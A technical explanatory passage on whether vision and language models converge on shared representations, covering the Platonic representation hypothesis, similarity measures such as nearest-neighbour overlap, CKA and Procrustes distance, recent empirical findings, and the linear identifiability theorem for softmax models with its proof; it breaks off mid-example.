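# Does a shared optimum explain why vision and language models represent things alike? Identifiability arguments for cross-modal convergence

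## What is the claim, and what kind of explanation is identifiability?

The Platonic representation hypothesis is the conjecture that neural networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input come to arrange what they process in similar ways, and that the similarity grows as the models grow. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Their most surprising evidence was that vision models and language models arrange matching images and captions partly alike, even when the vision model was trained without captions and the language model without images.

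One proposed explanation comes from identifiability theory, the part of statistics that studies whether data allow only one solution. If two models solve the same problem, and that problem has essentially one solution, the models have to match. Whether this reasoning applies to an image model and a text model depends on what problem each one solves.

### Encoders and their training

An encoder is a function $f$ that turns an input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the input's representation or embedding. One version of DINOv2, a vision model used in much of this research, turns a photograph into 768 numbers. Nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. Developers choose a quantity to minimise, such as prediction error, as the objective, and an algorithm adjusts the encoder in many small steps to lower it. Real training only approaches the population optimum, which is the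 best solution that unlimited data and perfect optimisation would give.

Many vision models learn without labels. SimCLR, a standard method, makes two altered copies of a photograph, for instance by cropping it in two places. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) describes the objective as pulling the representations of the two copies together and pushing those of different photographs apart. The two copies are called a positive pair, meaning two inputs that the objective treats as belonging together. Without the push, an encoder could achieve a perfect score by giving every photograph the same vector. DINOv2 also takes its positive pairs from crops of one photograph, but prevents this collapse by other means.

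Language models learn by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, write the probability that such a model gives to a next token $y$ after the text $x$ as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the representation of the text so far, and $g(y)$ is a vector the model learns for the candidate token. A larger inner product between them makes the token more likely. The objective is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow.

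### The hypothesis

Huh and colleagues call the real world $Z$ and treat images $X$ and text $Y$ as two projections of it. They conjecture that networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They use "statistical model of reality" to mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events in the world that generate the data. They propose that larger models, more data and more varied tasks drive the convergence.

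This combines two claims. One is that all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way, which earlier work had named the "Anna Karenina scenario", after the novel's line that happy families are all alike. The other is that what they share reflects the statistics of reality. A person could accept the first claim and doubt the second. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. Huh and colleagues themselves expect a close match only where the text is descriptive enough, since the word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green, while a photograph does.

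### Comparing two spaces that share no inputs

A vision model cannot process a caption, and the 17th number in its output has nothing to do with the 17th number in a language model's. The way round both obstacles is a set of images $x_i$ with captions $y_i$. Each encoder processes its own half, which gives a vector $u_i=f_{\text{img}}(x_i)$ for each image and a vector $v_i=f_{\text{text}}(y_i)$ for its caption. The comparison is between two tables of inner products, one within each space:

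$$u_i^\top u_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad v_i^\top v_j.$$

Huh and colleagues ask whether the language model places the word "apple" near "orange" when the vision model places a picture of an apple near a picture of an orange. They use the pairs of pictures and words only to measure this similarity, and neither model has to be trained on them.

A toy case with four items and two-dimensional representations shows how the usual measures work. Text encoder A produces the image encoder's layout rotated by a quarter turn. Text encoder B produces the same layout with the second coordinate stretched fourfold.

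| | Dog | Wolf | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| Text encoder A | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | (1, −2) |
| Text encoder B | (2, 4) | (2, −4) | (−2, 4) | (−2, −4) |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the one Huh and colleagues rely on. For each item $i$, take the set $S_{\text{img}}(i)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours among the images and the set $S_{\text{text}}(i)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours among the captions, and average the overlap:

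$$m_{\text{NN}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_{\text{img}}(i)\cap S_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k=1$, the image encoder pairs dog with wolf and car with truck. Encoder A does the same and scores 1. In encoder B, the dog's nearest neighbour is the car, and the score is 0. In the original experiments, $k$ was 10 and $n$ was 1,024, so two unrelated representations would score about 0.01 by chance. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16.

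Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all the pairwise relations, near and far. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Put the image representations in the rows of a matrix $U$ and the text representations in the rows of $V$, and subtract each column's mean. The linear version is then

$$\text{CKA}(U,V)=\frac{\|V^\top U\|_F^2}{\|U^\top U\|_F\,\|V^\top V\|_F},$$

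where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Geometrically, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, it is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables of inner products. It runs from 0 to 1. Encoder A scores 1 and encoder B scores $512/1088\approx0.47$. Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA and preferred neighbours, on the ground that the exact similarity of an orange to Bill Gates may not matter much.

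The most direct comparison looks for the rotation that best lays one set of points on the other. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

$$d(U,V)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|UQ-V\|_F.$$

The matrix $Q$ may also reflect the points, and the literature generally says "rotation" for both. For encoder A the distance is 0, since a quarter turn fits perfectly. For encoder B no rotation improves on leaving the points where they are. Each of the four items is then off by 3, so the distance is $\sqrt{4\cdot 9}=6$. This distance depends on the units. If we first scale both matrices to unit norm, the squared distance for B is 0.4, and *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) gives a range of 0 to 2 for this version.

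A rotation between two 768-dimensional spaces has about 295,000 free parameters, so a good fit on the items used to determine it is weak evidence. Testing the rotation on other items is more informative. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), for example, uses some of the words to fit one rotation between a language model's word vectors and a vision model's, and finds that the same rotation approximately fits the remaining words.

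The measures differ in which changes they ignore. The survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, lists the following, taking cosine similarity as the way to find neighbours:

| Measure | Perfect match | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Shifting all points | Other invertible linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | 1 | unchanged | unchanged | can change | can change |
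| Linear CKA | 1 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | unchanged | changes, unless normalised | changes, unless centred | can change |

None of these measures is invariant to a general linear map, and Kornblith and colleagues argue that a useful measure shouldn't be. Such a measure would give the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as test items. It would also discard the relative scale of different directions, which they found to be consistent across networks.

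Encoder B is an invertible linear map of the image encoder, so a theorem that guarantees agreement "up to a linear map" counts the two as the same, even though their neighbour score is zero. Agreement up to a rotation would give a perfect score on all three measures. Inferring either kind of agreement from a high score is weaker still. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges the criteria in a lattice from weak to strong, with neighbour overlap near the bottom and the convergence that the hypothesis claims at the top.

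### Identifiability

Suppose an instrument returns readings from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $a+b$, where $a$ is the true quantity and $b$ is the instrument's bias. Unlimited readings reveal the mean, say 5. They can't separate $a=2, b=3$ from $a=4, b=1$, because both produce exactly the same readings. The mean is identifiable and the pair $(a,b)$ is not. In general, a model with parameters $\theta$ is identifiable if

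$$p_\theta=p_{\theta'}\;\Longrightarrow\;\theta=\theta',$$

that is, if two settings that predict the same data must be the same setting.

Even in the failed case, we know that any solution can be turned into any other by adding some amount to $a$ and subtracting the same amount from $b$. Statisticians say that the pair is identifiable "up to" such a shift, where "up to" introduces the class of changes that we cannot detect from the data. The smaller this class is, the more a result tells us.

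Neural networks fail the strict definition. Roeder and colleagues give the example of swapping two neurons in a hidden layer together with all their connections, which changes the parameters but not the function. Identifiability theory for networks therefore concerns the encoder as a function. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines a representation as identifiable up to a group $\mathcal H$ of transformations if, for any two minimisers of the objective with encoders $f$ and $f'$, some $h$ in $\mathcal H$ gives $f=h\circ f'$. The definition also allows a small error $\epsilon$, since one cannot expect exact equality from real models.

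The formula for next-token prediction shows where such a class comes from. If we replace every $f(x)$ by $Af(x)$ and every $g(y)$ by $(A^{-1})^\top g(y)$, for any invertible matrix $A$, all the inner products stay the same, and so do the predictions. Even unlimited text could therefore determine $f$ only up to an invertible linear map, at best. Roeder and colleagues proved that this is the only freedom left if the possible targets are varied enough.

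### The shared-optimum argument

Applied to the hypothesis, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The image model and the text model solve the same problem. If one relabels every image and every caption by the world state it depicts, the two objectives become one.
2. Both models reach a population optimum of that problem.
3. Any two optima differ only by a transformation from a simple class $\mathcal H$, such as the rotations.
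4. Therefore a single $h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies $f_{\text{text}}(y)=h(f_{\text{img}}(x))$ for every image $x$ and caption $y$ of the same world state.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, give the clearest current example. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is trained on pairs of related inputs, called positive pairs, to predict one input's embedding from the other's. In their idealised setting, each modality $m$ maps a world state $z$ to an observation $g_m(z)$, and different states give different observations. Applying an encoder $f_m$ to these observations gives a function $f_m\circ g_m$ on world states. If the positive pairs in both modalities link the same states with the same probabilities, the two modalities' functions minimise the same objective. If the minimisers of that objective are also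 unique up to rotation, the two functions differ only by a rotation.

In the cross-modal case, the premise that both models solve the same problem has to be shown. For Roeder and colleagues it holds by construction, because they compare two solutions from one model family that fit the same distribution. Their theorem does not relate photographs to sentences. DINOv2 learns from image crops, while a language model learns to predict how a text continues.

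The argument explains convergence in the way a bowl's shape explains why two marbles released on opposite sides come to rest in the same place. The bowl has one lowest point, so their paths don't matter. In a flat-bottomed trough, both marbles would reach the lowest height but could still lie far apart. The lowest point also doesn't determine where a marble is while it's rolling, and Reizinger and colleagues stress that most of this theory assumes infinite data and completed training. The argument doesn't hold in reverse either. Li (2026) points out in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that a good match after a fitted rotation shows that an aligning rotation exists, but not whether the optimum is unique.

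### Recovering the same hidden variables

Models can also learn matching representations without sharing an objective. Reizinger and colleagues imagine a renderer that produces each image from hidden variables such as an object's type, position and colour. An encoder might recover these variables, up to harmless changes of description such as giving a colour in RGB or HSV coordinates. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formulates the Platonic hypothesis in this way, with one hidden space and a separate generator for each modality. If the image encoder recovers the hidden variables $u$ as $Au$ and the text encoder recovers them as $Bu$, with $A$ and $B$ invertible, then $BA^{-1}$ maps the image representation to the text representation, however different the two objectives were.

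Nelson and colleagues give the two routes different names. Statistical identifiability means that training gives the same representation every time, whatever it may correspond to. Structural identifiability means that the representation corresponds to a hidden component of the process that generated the data. The shared-optimum argument uses only the statistical kind, so it could account for convergence without showing that the models converge on reality. The structural kind would support the hypothesis's larger claim, but it requires assumptions about how the world produces images and text. One well-known structural theorem, for contrastive learning, assumes that the alterations of an image spread evenly in every direction of the hidden space. Nelson and colleagues note that nobody can check this in practice without already having the hidden variables.

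## How closely do vision and language representations agree?

If vision and language representations matched up to a rotation, their mutual nearest-neighbour score would be 1 on any set of pairs, but the best score in the original experiments was 0.16. The agreement to be explained is therefore partial, and researchers disagree about how far it extends and whether it is still growing.

### The 2024 measurements

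Huh and colleagues first tested 78 vision models on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, counting a task as solved if a model reached 80% of the best result achieved by any of them. They then grouped the models by performance and averaged the neighbour score within each group, using ten neighbours among 1,000 photographs of places. The strong models resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Sixty of the 78 were fairly small networks that differed mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic, so part of the variation among the weak models reflects poor training data.

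The cross-modal test compared language models from three families, BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA (an open reproduction of LLaMA), with five kinds of vision model: classifiers trained on labelled images; masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn to fill in hidden patches of a picture; DINOv2 models; CLIP models, which learn by matching images with captions; and CLIP models further trained in classification. The test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions.

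Each layer of a network gives its own representation, and nobody knows in advance which layers should match. Huh and colleagues compared every vision layer with every language layer and reported the highest score. For the language model, they averaged the vectors over the words of each caption. When they used only the last token's vector, they found no strong signal.

The score rose roughly in a straight line with the quality of the language model, measured by how few bits the model needs to encode a byte of web text. Better vision models also scored higher. CLIP models agreed most with language models, as expected from their training on captions, and lost some of that agreement after further training on classification. A score of 0.16 means that, on average, 1.6 of an image's ten nearest images have captions among the ten nearest to its own caption, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues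 left open whether the remaining gap from perfect agreement is noise or a real difference.

### Ten neighbours among millions

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with more candidates. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for neighbours in larger collections, or galleries, of up to 15 million pairs. With DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, the scores were:

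| Gallery | Ten neighbours as a share of the gallery | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 1% | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.00007% | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Both rows compare the same two models, but the score depends on finer distinctions when the gallery is larger. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia images, there may be only a few other vehicles to match with a photograph of a car, and any sensible representation will place it near them. Among millions, the nearest image may show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption names the same make of car in any pose. Both are good neighbours, but they are different items. In the DINOv2 space, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 when the gallery grew to a million.

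When Koepke and colleagues let $k$ grow with the gallery, at $k=n/100$, the score stayed stable. A toy calculation shows why the two results fit together. Suppose that two models agree only on broad categories, each covering a share $p$ of the gallery, and order the items within a category independently. As long as a category holds at least $k$ items, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{k}{pn}.$$

With $k=n/100$ this is $0.01/p$, whatever the size of the gallery. With $k=10$ it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The real score fell more slowly, by a factor of about 17 while the gallery grew almost 15,000-fold, so the models share something finer than one level of categories. Some of this finer agreement is trivial, though. Most of the surviving matches that Koepke and colleagues display are near-duplicates that their filter missed, such as a crop shifted by a few pixels.

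A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level in a gallery of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would have the same neighbours at every scale, so beating chance isn't the relevant test.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether any two models would diverge in so large a gallery by comparing pairs of models from the same modality, in galleries of up to a million items. With a single neighbour, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes kept a score of about 0.6, and two DINOv2 models stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which do not share a training recipe, agreed less, but their score also held up far better than those of the cross-modal pairs. The same-modality scores fell by half at most, while the cross-modal score fell about fiftyfold. The cross-modal score also fell with larger models, with other model families,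 and when the best layers were chosen again at each gallery size. Video and audio encoders showed the same pattern against text in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

### The influence of captions, images and pairings

Two language models given the same caption receive the same information, but a photograph and its caption contain different information. Poor captions could therefore explain the gap. Huh and colleagues found that denser captions raise the score. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini, Google's model, write a description of about 500 words for each of the million Wikipedia images. This raised the scores at every gallery size, but they still fell as the gallery grew. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, and it remained well below the agreement between two vision models. Missing detail in the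 text accounts for part of the gap, but these longer descriptions don't close it.

Alignment also depends on which images are used. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, rotated the representations of four large vision models into a common space and measured how far the models lay from their consensus on each of the 1,024 Wikipedia images. They then compared vision and language models on selected subsets of the images, using a version of CKA restricted to items that are neighbours in both spaces. Vision–language alignment was up to twice as high for images on which the vision models agreed as for images chosen at random or images on which they disagreed. Removing the quarter of images with the most disagreement raised the alignment for every pair of models, and removing the quarter with the least disagreement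 lowered it.

Language models played no part in selecting those images, so the result isn't circular. The 0.16 figure therefore reflects the test set as much as the models. Hosseini and colleagues have not yet identified what the high-agreement images have in common. Each might simply show one obvious object, which would make it easy to caption.

Real images and texts do not come in one-to-one pairs either, since one picture has many valid descriptions. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and added the images one at a time. The ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, even though they accepted any image of the right prompt as a match. It fell because an image's nearest neighbours became the other images of its own prompt, while a prompt's nearest neighbours were still other prompts. CKA on the same representations stayed between 0.63 and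 0.66. This particular drop is a fault of the neighbour score, as Koepke and colleagues say, and should not count as evidence that the models disagree.

### Calibration against shuffled captions

Comparisons between small and large models have a different problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two features of large models raise similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated.

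One is width, the number of coordinates in a representation. Take $n$ items and give each one random, independent features with unit variance, $d_x$ of them in one model and $d_y$ in the other. The sample covariance matrix $\tilde C$ between the two sets should be zero, but in a finite sample every entry is slightly off, and the errors add up:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde C\|_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

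If both models have width $d$, linear CKA for such random features is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 features and 1,024 items, two unrelated representations would score about 0.5. The effect is usually smaller for real features because they are correlated with one another, but it grows with width, and the widest language model in the original comparison has 8,192 coordinates. The neighbour score mostly avoids this problem because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width.

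The other feature is depth. Searching all pairs of layers and keeping the best score gives deeper models more chances of a lucky match.

The remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that each image has a wrong one, and to repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this hundreds of times shows what scores these two models produce without any real correspondence. Let $\tau$ be the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

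$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5, and 0.56 if $\tau$ is 0.1. A perfect score remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items, and measured how strongly each alignment score correlated with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. For the neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. They also tried a version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances, and found no alignment after calibration. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's pupil, who wrote about relations. It is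 weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two representations with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but not the other way round.

Calibration mainly removes the upward trend with model size, and the scores can still be well above zero. On the same 1,024 images, Koepke and colleagues found calibrated CKA scores of 0.66 to 0.82 once they replaced the short Wikipedia captions with fuller ones. They also doubt that the surviving agreement is local in any strong sense, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, which is the range where agreement holds up in any gallery. They interpret the global similarity that fades under calibration and the local similarity that survives it as reflecting the same coarse overlap.

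### Coarse layout and fine order

Koepke and colleagues examined that overlap on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes allow comparison within and between categories. They used both CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each space and correlates the two rankings. They took the agreement between two vision models as the ceiling. Vision–language pairs reached 83–92% of that ceiling on CKA but only 51–58% on RSA.

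The difference comes from how the measures weigh the directions in which representations vary. CKA gives most weight to the few directions with the largest variance, while many of RSA's rankings depend on small differences along the others. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three leading directions of DINOv2 and of OpenLLaMA, the RSA score between them was 0.75. Adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. Those three directions account for about 30% of the variance in each model and 80% of the weight in CKA. Across 12 language models, agreement was almost always highest with three directions. The remaining directions agree between two vision models and between two language models, so they aren't noise.

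Koepke and colleagues summarise this as shared coarse structure and divergent fine structure, but their figures only partly fit that summary. Within a single ImageNet class, vision–language pairs reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling on RSA, closer than they came on the ranking of all pairs. Averaging each class to one point gave a score of 0.79, against 0.94 for the weakest pair of vision models, so even the coarse layout doesn't match fully.

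### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the contrast between local and global similarity mixes up two questions. The neighbour score compares only which items are close to each other, while CKA also depends on how close they are. A fair comparison needs a global measure that ignores how close they are too.

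You et al. compare global structure using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the items without a loop. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that the image and caption trees have in common. All 204 model pairs scored above chance after calibration, and the score generally rose with model size. Across the pairs, it correlated at 0.968 with the ordinary neighbour score. They conclude that agreement on relations extends from neighbourhoods to the global structure.

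That correlation is less striking than it looks because the two measures overlap by construction. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The tree is also built from the same 1,024 items, so it can't show what happens at a finer scale.

Their test of distances is more informative. For each link or neighbour pair that both spaces share, they compare its lengths $D_X$ and $D_Y$, after putting the two spaces on a common scale, and weight it by

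$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ sets the tolerance for differences in length. A 10% difference reduces the weight to 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and to almost nothing at $\tau=0.01$. The neighbour score kept 86% of its value at $\tau=1$, 39% at $\tau=0.1$ and 6% at $\tau=0.01$, roughly as expected if the typical shared pair differed in length by 15–20%. The tree score fell in nearly the same way.

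Some loss of agreement is inevitable under a stricter test, as You and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, the rise in agreement with model size flattened as they required distances to match more closely. Bigger models increasingly have the same neighbours across modalities, but the precision with which their distances match does not improve as much.

### Directions between items

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compare directions instead. Two maps of a city may place the station at different points on the page and still agree on the direction from the station to the harbour. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the aligned representations of item $i$ in two models, the pointwise measure is $\cos(a_i,b_i)$ and the displacement measure is

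$$\cos(a_i-a_j,\;b_i-b_j).$$

The study used 25 vision models and 19 language models. For each pair, it reduced both representation spaces to the same number of dimensions, rescaled every direction to equal variance (whitening), and fitted one rotation between them on some items before testing it on others. The items were either captioned photographs or concepts such as "dog", with each concept represented by the average of its examples.

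| Pair of models | Photographs: pointwise | Photographs: displacement | Concepts: pointwise | Concepts: displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision–vision | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Language–language | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Vision–language | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The displacement measure was near zero for untrained networks, so the agreement comes from training. It also does not depend on CLIP's exposure to captions. A DINO model, which is trained without captions, scored 0.306 against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and a CLIP model scored 0.311.

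Shang and colleagues take this as evidence that models do converge on a shared reality, visible in directions but not in positions. The table supports a weaker claim, since a cosine of 0.31 corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees and 0.49 to about 61, where 90 would mean no relation. The advantage over the pointwise measure also comes partly from how the scores are computed. The team adds each model's average vector back before comparing points, and any mismatch between these averages lowers the pointwise score but cancels out of a displacement.

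If one representation is an invertible linear map of another, whitening leaves only a rotation between them, provided that no dimensions are lost. Text encoder B in the earlier toy example, with its stretched second coordinate, would therefore match the image encoder perfectly under this procedure. The test comes close to directly checking for agreement up to a linear map, and vision and language models fall well short of that agreement. The theorem on next-token prediction guarantees it for two models that fit the same distribution.

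### Is agreement still rising?

The original paper predicted that alignment would keep growing as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, including many newer than the 2024 models. They fitted a line relating alignment with DINOv2 to benchmark performance for the original models, then tested how well it predicted the newer ones.

Whether the trend holds for newer models depends on the benchmark. On tests of science questions, general knowledge, mathematics and logic, the newer models did not follow the trend line. $R^2$ ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, and a negative value means that the line predicted worse than the newer models' average would have. The result was the same when Koepke and colleagues left out models with additional training after the basic next-token stage. The trend partly continued on plain language modelling, which is close to the measure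 that Huh and colleagues used, and on a test of common-sense sentence completion, with $R^2$ of 0.49 and 0.30. Alignment thus seems to track skill at predicting text more than skill at reasoning.

The trend also depends on gallery size. Among a million candidates, better language models no longer had noticeably higher ten-neighbour scores, but the trend returned at $k=n/100$. In all of these results, the vision model is fixed or varies only within families such as DINOv2, and nobody has yet measured the effect of improving the vision and language models together at the largest scale.

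### What a theory has to explain

Write $m(k,n)$ for the neighbour score with $k$ neighbours among $n$ items. An explanation of the actual agreement has to account for four facts:

1. On the Wikipedia captions, $m$ is about 0.1 to 0.16 for good models when $k$ is 1% of $n$. It falls towards zero as $k/n$ shrinks, while two models of the same modality continue to agree.
2. In the 1% range, agreement on which items are neighbours rises with skill at language modelling. Agreement on exact distances rises much less, if at all.
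3. Fuller captions and less ambiguous images (as judged by other vision models) raise the agreement, but longer captions stop helping well below the same-modality level.
4. A large gap remains even after whitening and a fitted rotation, so a linear change of coordinates doesn't account for the difference.

A theorem that proves exact agreement can only partly explain why vision and language models represent things alike. A full explanation would also have to cover how far real models depart from the optimum, and why that departure preserves a few leading directions but disturbs the rest.

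## How does a shared optimum force two models to agree?

Roeder and colleagues proved that, for a large class of models, two networks that make identical predictions must have last-layer representations related by an invertible linear map. Such a map can still change both the neighbour score and CKA.

### The theorem

The models all have the form given earlier for next-token prediction, in which the probability of a target $y$ given an input $x$ is $\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)$ divided by the sum of the same expression over a set $S$ of candidate targets. Both $f(x)$ and $g(y)$ are vectors of $M$ numbers. In a language model, $S$ is the vocabulary and $g$ is a table with one vector per token. In a classifier, $S$ is the list of classes. The form also covers contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which trains an image model to pick out which of several patches comes from the same picture as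 a given patch. In CPC, $S$ contains the right patch and some distractors.

Suppose that two models, $(f,g)$ and $(f',g')$, give the same probability to every target after every input, and that the targets are varied enough in a sense explained below. The theorem says that there is an invertible $M\times M$ matrix $A$ with

$$f'(x)=Af(x)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) adds the corresponding result for the target vectors. If we subtract one reference target's vector from every target vector, then $g' = (A^{-1})^\top g$. The two models need the same $M$ and the same list of targets, but their architectures can otherwise differ.

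The connection to a shared optimum comes from the training loss. The average of $-\log p(y\mid x)$ over the data splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss}=H(\text{data})+\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first part is the unpredictability of the data, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they are equal. If the models are flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, every population optimum therefore makes the same predictions, and the theorem applies. If they aren't, two models could have the same loss and still predict different things. Nelson and colleagues add a condition on the richness of the model class for this reason.

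### The proof

Take one input $x$ and two candidate targets, $y_A$ and $y_B$. Since the two models agree on both probabilities, they agree on the ratio. The sum in the denominator is the same for both targets, so it cancels:

$$\frac{\exp\big(f'(x)^\top g'(y_A)\big)}{\exp\big(f'(x)^\top g'(y_B)\big)}=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y_A)\big)}{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y_B)\big)}.$$

Taking logarithms removes the exponentials:

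$$\big(g'(y_A)-g'(y_B)\big)^\top f'(x)=\big(g(y_A)-g(y_B)\big)^\top f(x).$$

Each side is the log-odds of $y_A$ over $y_B$. The equation relates $f'(x)$ to $f(x)$ along a single direction in each space, namely the difference between two target vectors. A vector with $M$ coordinates needs $M$ independent equations of this kind. So choose $M$ pairs of targets and put their difference vectors into the columns of two matrices, $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. The equations combine into

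$$L'^\top f'(x)=L^\top f(x).$$

If $L'$ is invertible, we can solve for $f'(x)$:

$$f'(x)=(L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top f(x)=Af(x).$$

If $L$ is also invertible, so is $A$. With a fixed vocabulary, the same $M$ pairs work for every input, so the same matrix $A$ relates the two representations for every $x$. The networks that compute $f$ and $f'$ can be highly nonlinear, but the relation between their representations is linear because both models turn them into predictions through an inner product.

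### Why the targets must be varied

The proof requires $L$ and $L'$ to be invertible, so the difference vectors must span all $M$ dimensions. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. A classifier with $K$ classes has at most $K-1$ independent differences, since one class serves as the reference, so $K$ must be at least $M+1$. The ten classes of the image dataset CIFAR-10 can therefore determine a representation of at most nine dimensions. Language models have far more targets than this minimum. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens.

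Having enough targets isn't sufficient. *All or None* (2024) gives a counterexample with three tokens in two dimensions, whose vectors $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ differ only in the second coordinate. The first coordinate of $f(x)$ therefore adds the same amount to every token's score, and this amount cancels from the probabilities. Adding a cosine wave to that coordinate leaves every prediction unchanged, but no linear map relates the old representation to the new one.

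Roeder and colleagues argue that an exact failure like this has probability zero in a network with random initial weights and enough targets. A near failure is more plausible. If some direction hardly affects any prediction, the smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ of $L'$ is close to zero, and inverting $L'$ can magnify a small disagreement in log-odds by a factor of $1/\sigma_{\min}$. With $\sigma_{\min}=0.01$, a disagreement of 0.1 could move the representation by 10. Roeder and colleagues suggest choosing other targets until $L'$ is better conditioned, which helps only if some targets differ along the weak direction.

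### Same predictions, different neighbours

An example with $M=2$ shows what the matrix $A$ can do. Let the three targets have the vectors $g(y_0)=(0,0)$, $g(y_1)=(1,0)$ and $g(y_2)=(0,1)$, and take three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The second model uses

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1/4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (A^{-1})^\top=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

It divides the first coordinate of every input's representation by four and multiplies the first coordinate of every target's vector by four.

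| Input | First model, $f(x)$ | Second model, $Af(x)$ | Probabilities of $y_0, y_1, y_2$ in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (1, 1) | (0.25, 1) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 |
| $b$ | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 |
| $c$ | (1, 3) | (0.25, 3) | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 |

For input $b$, for instance, the score of $y_1$ is $2\times1$ in the first model and $0.5\times4$ in the second. No amount of data could favour one model over the other. Their cosine similarities, however, are different:

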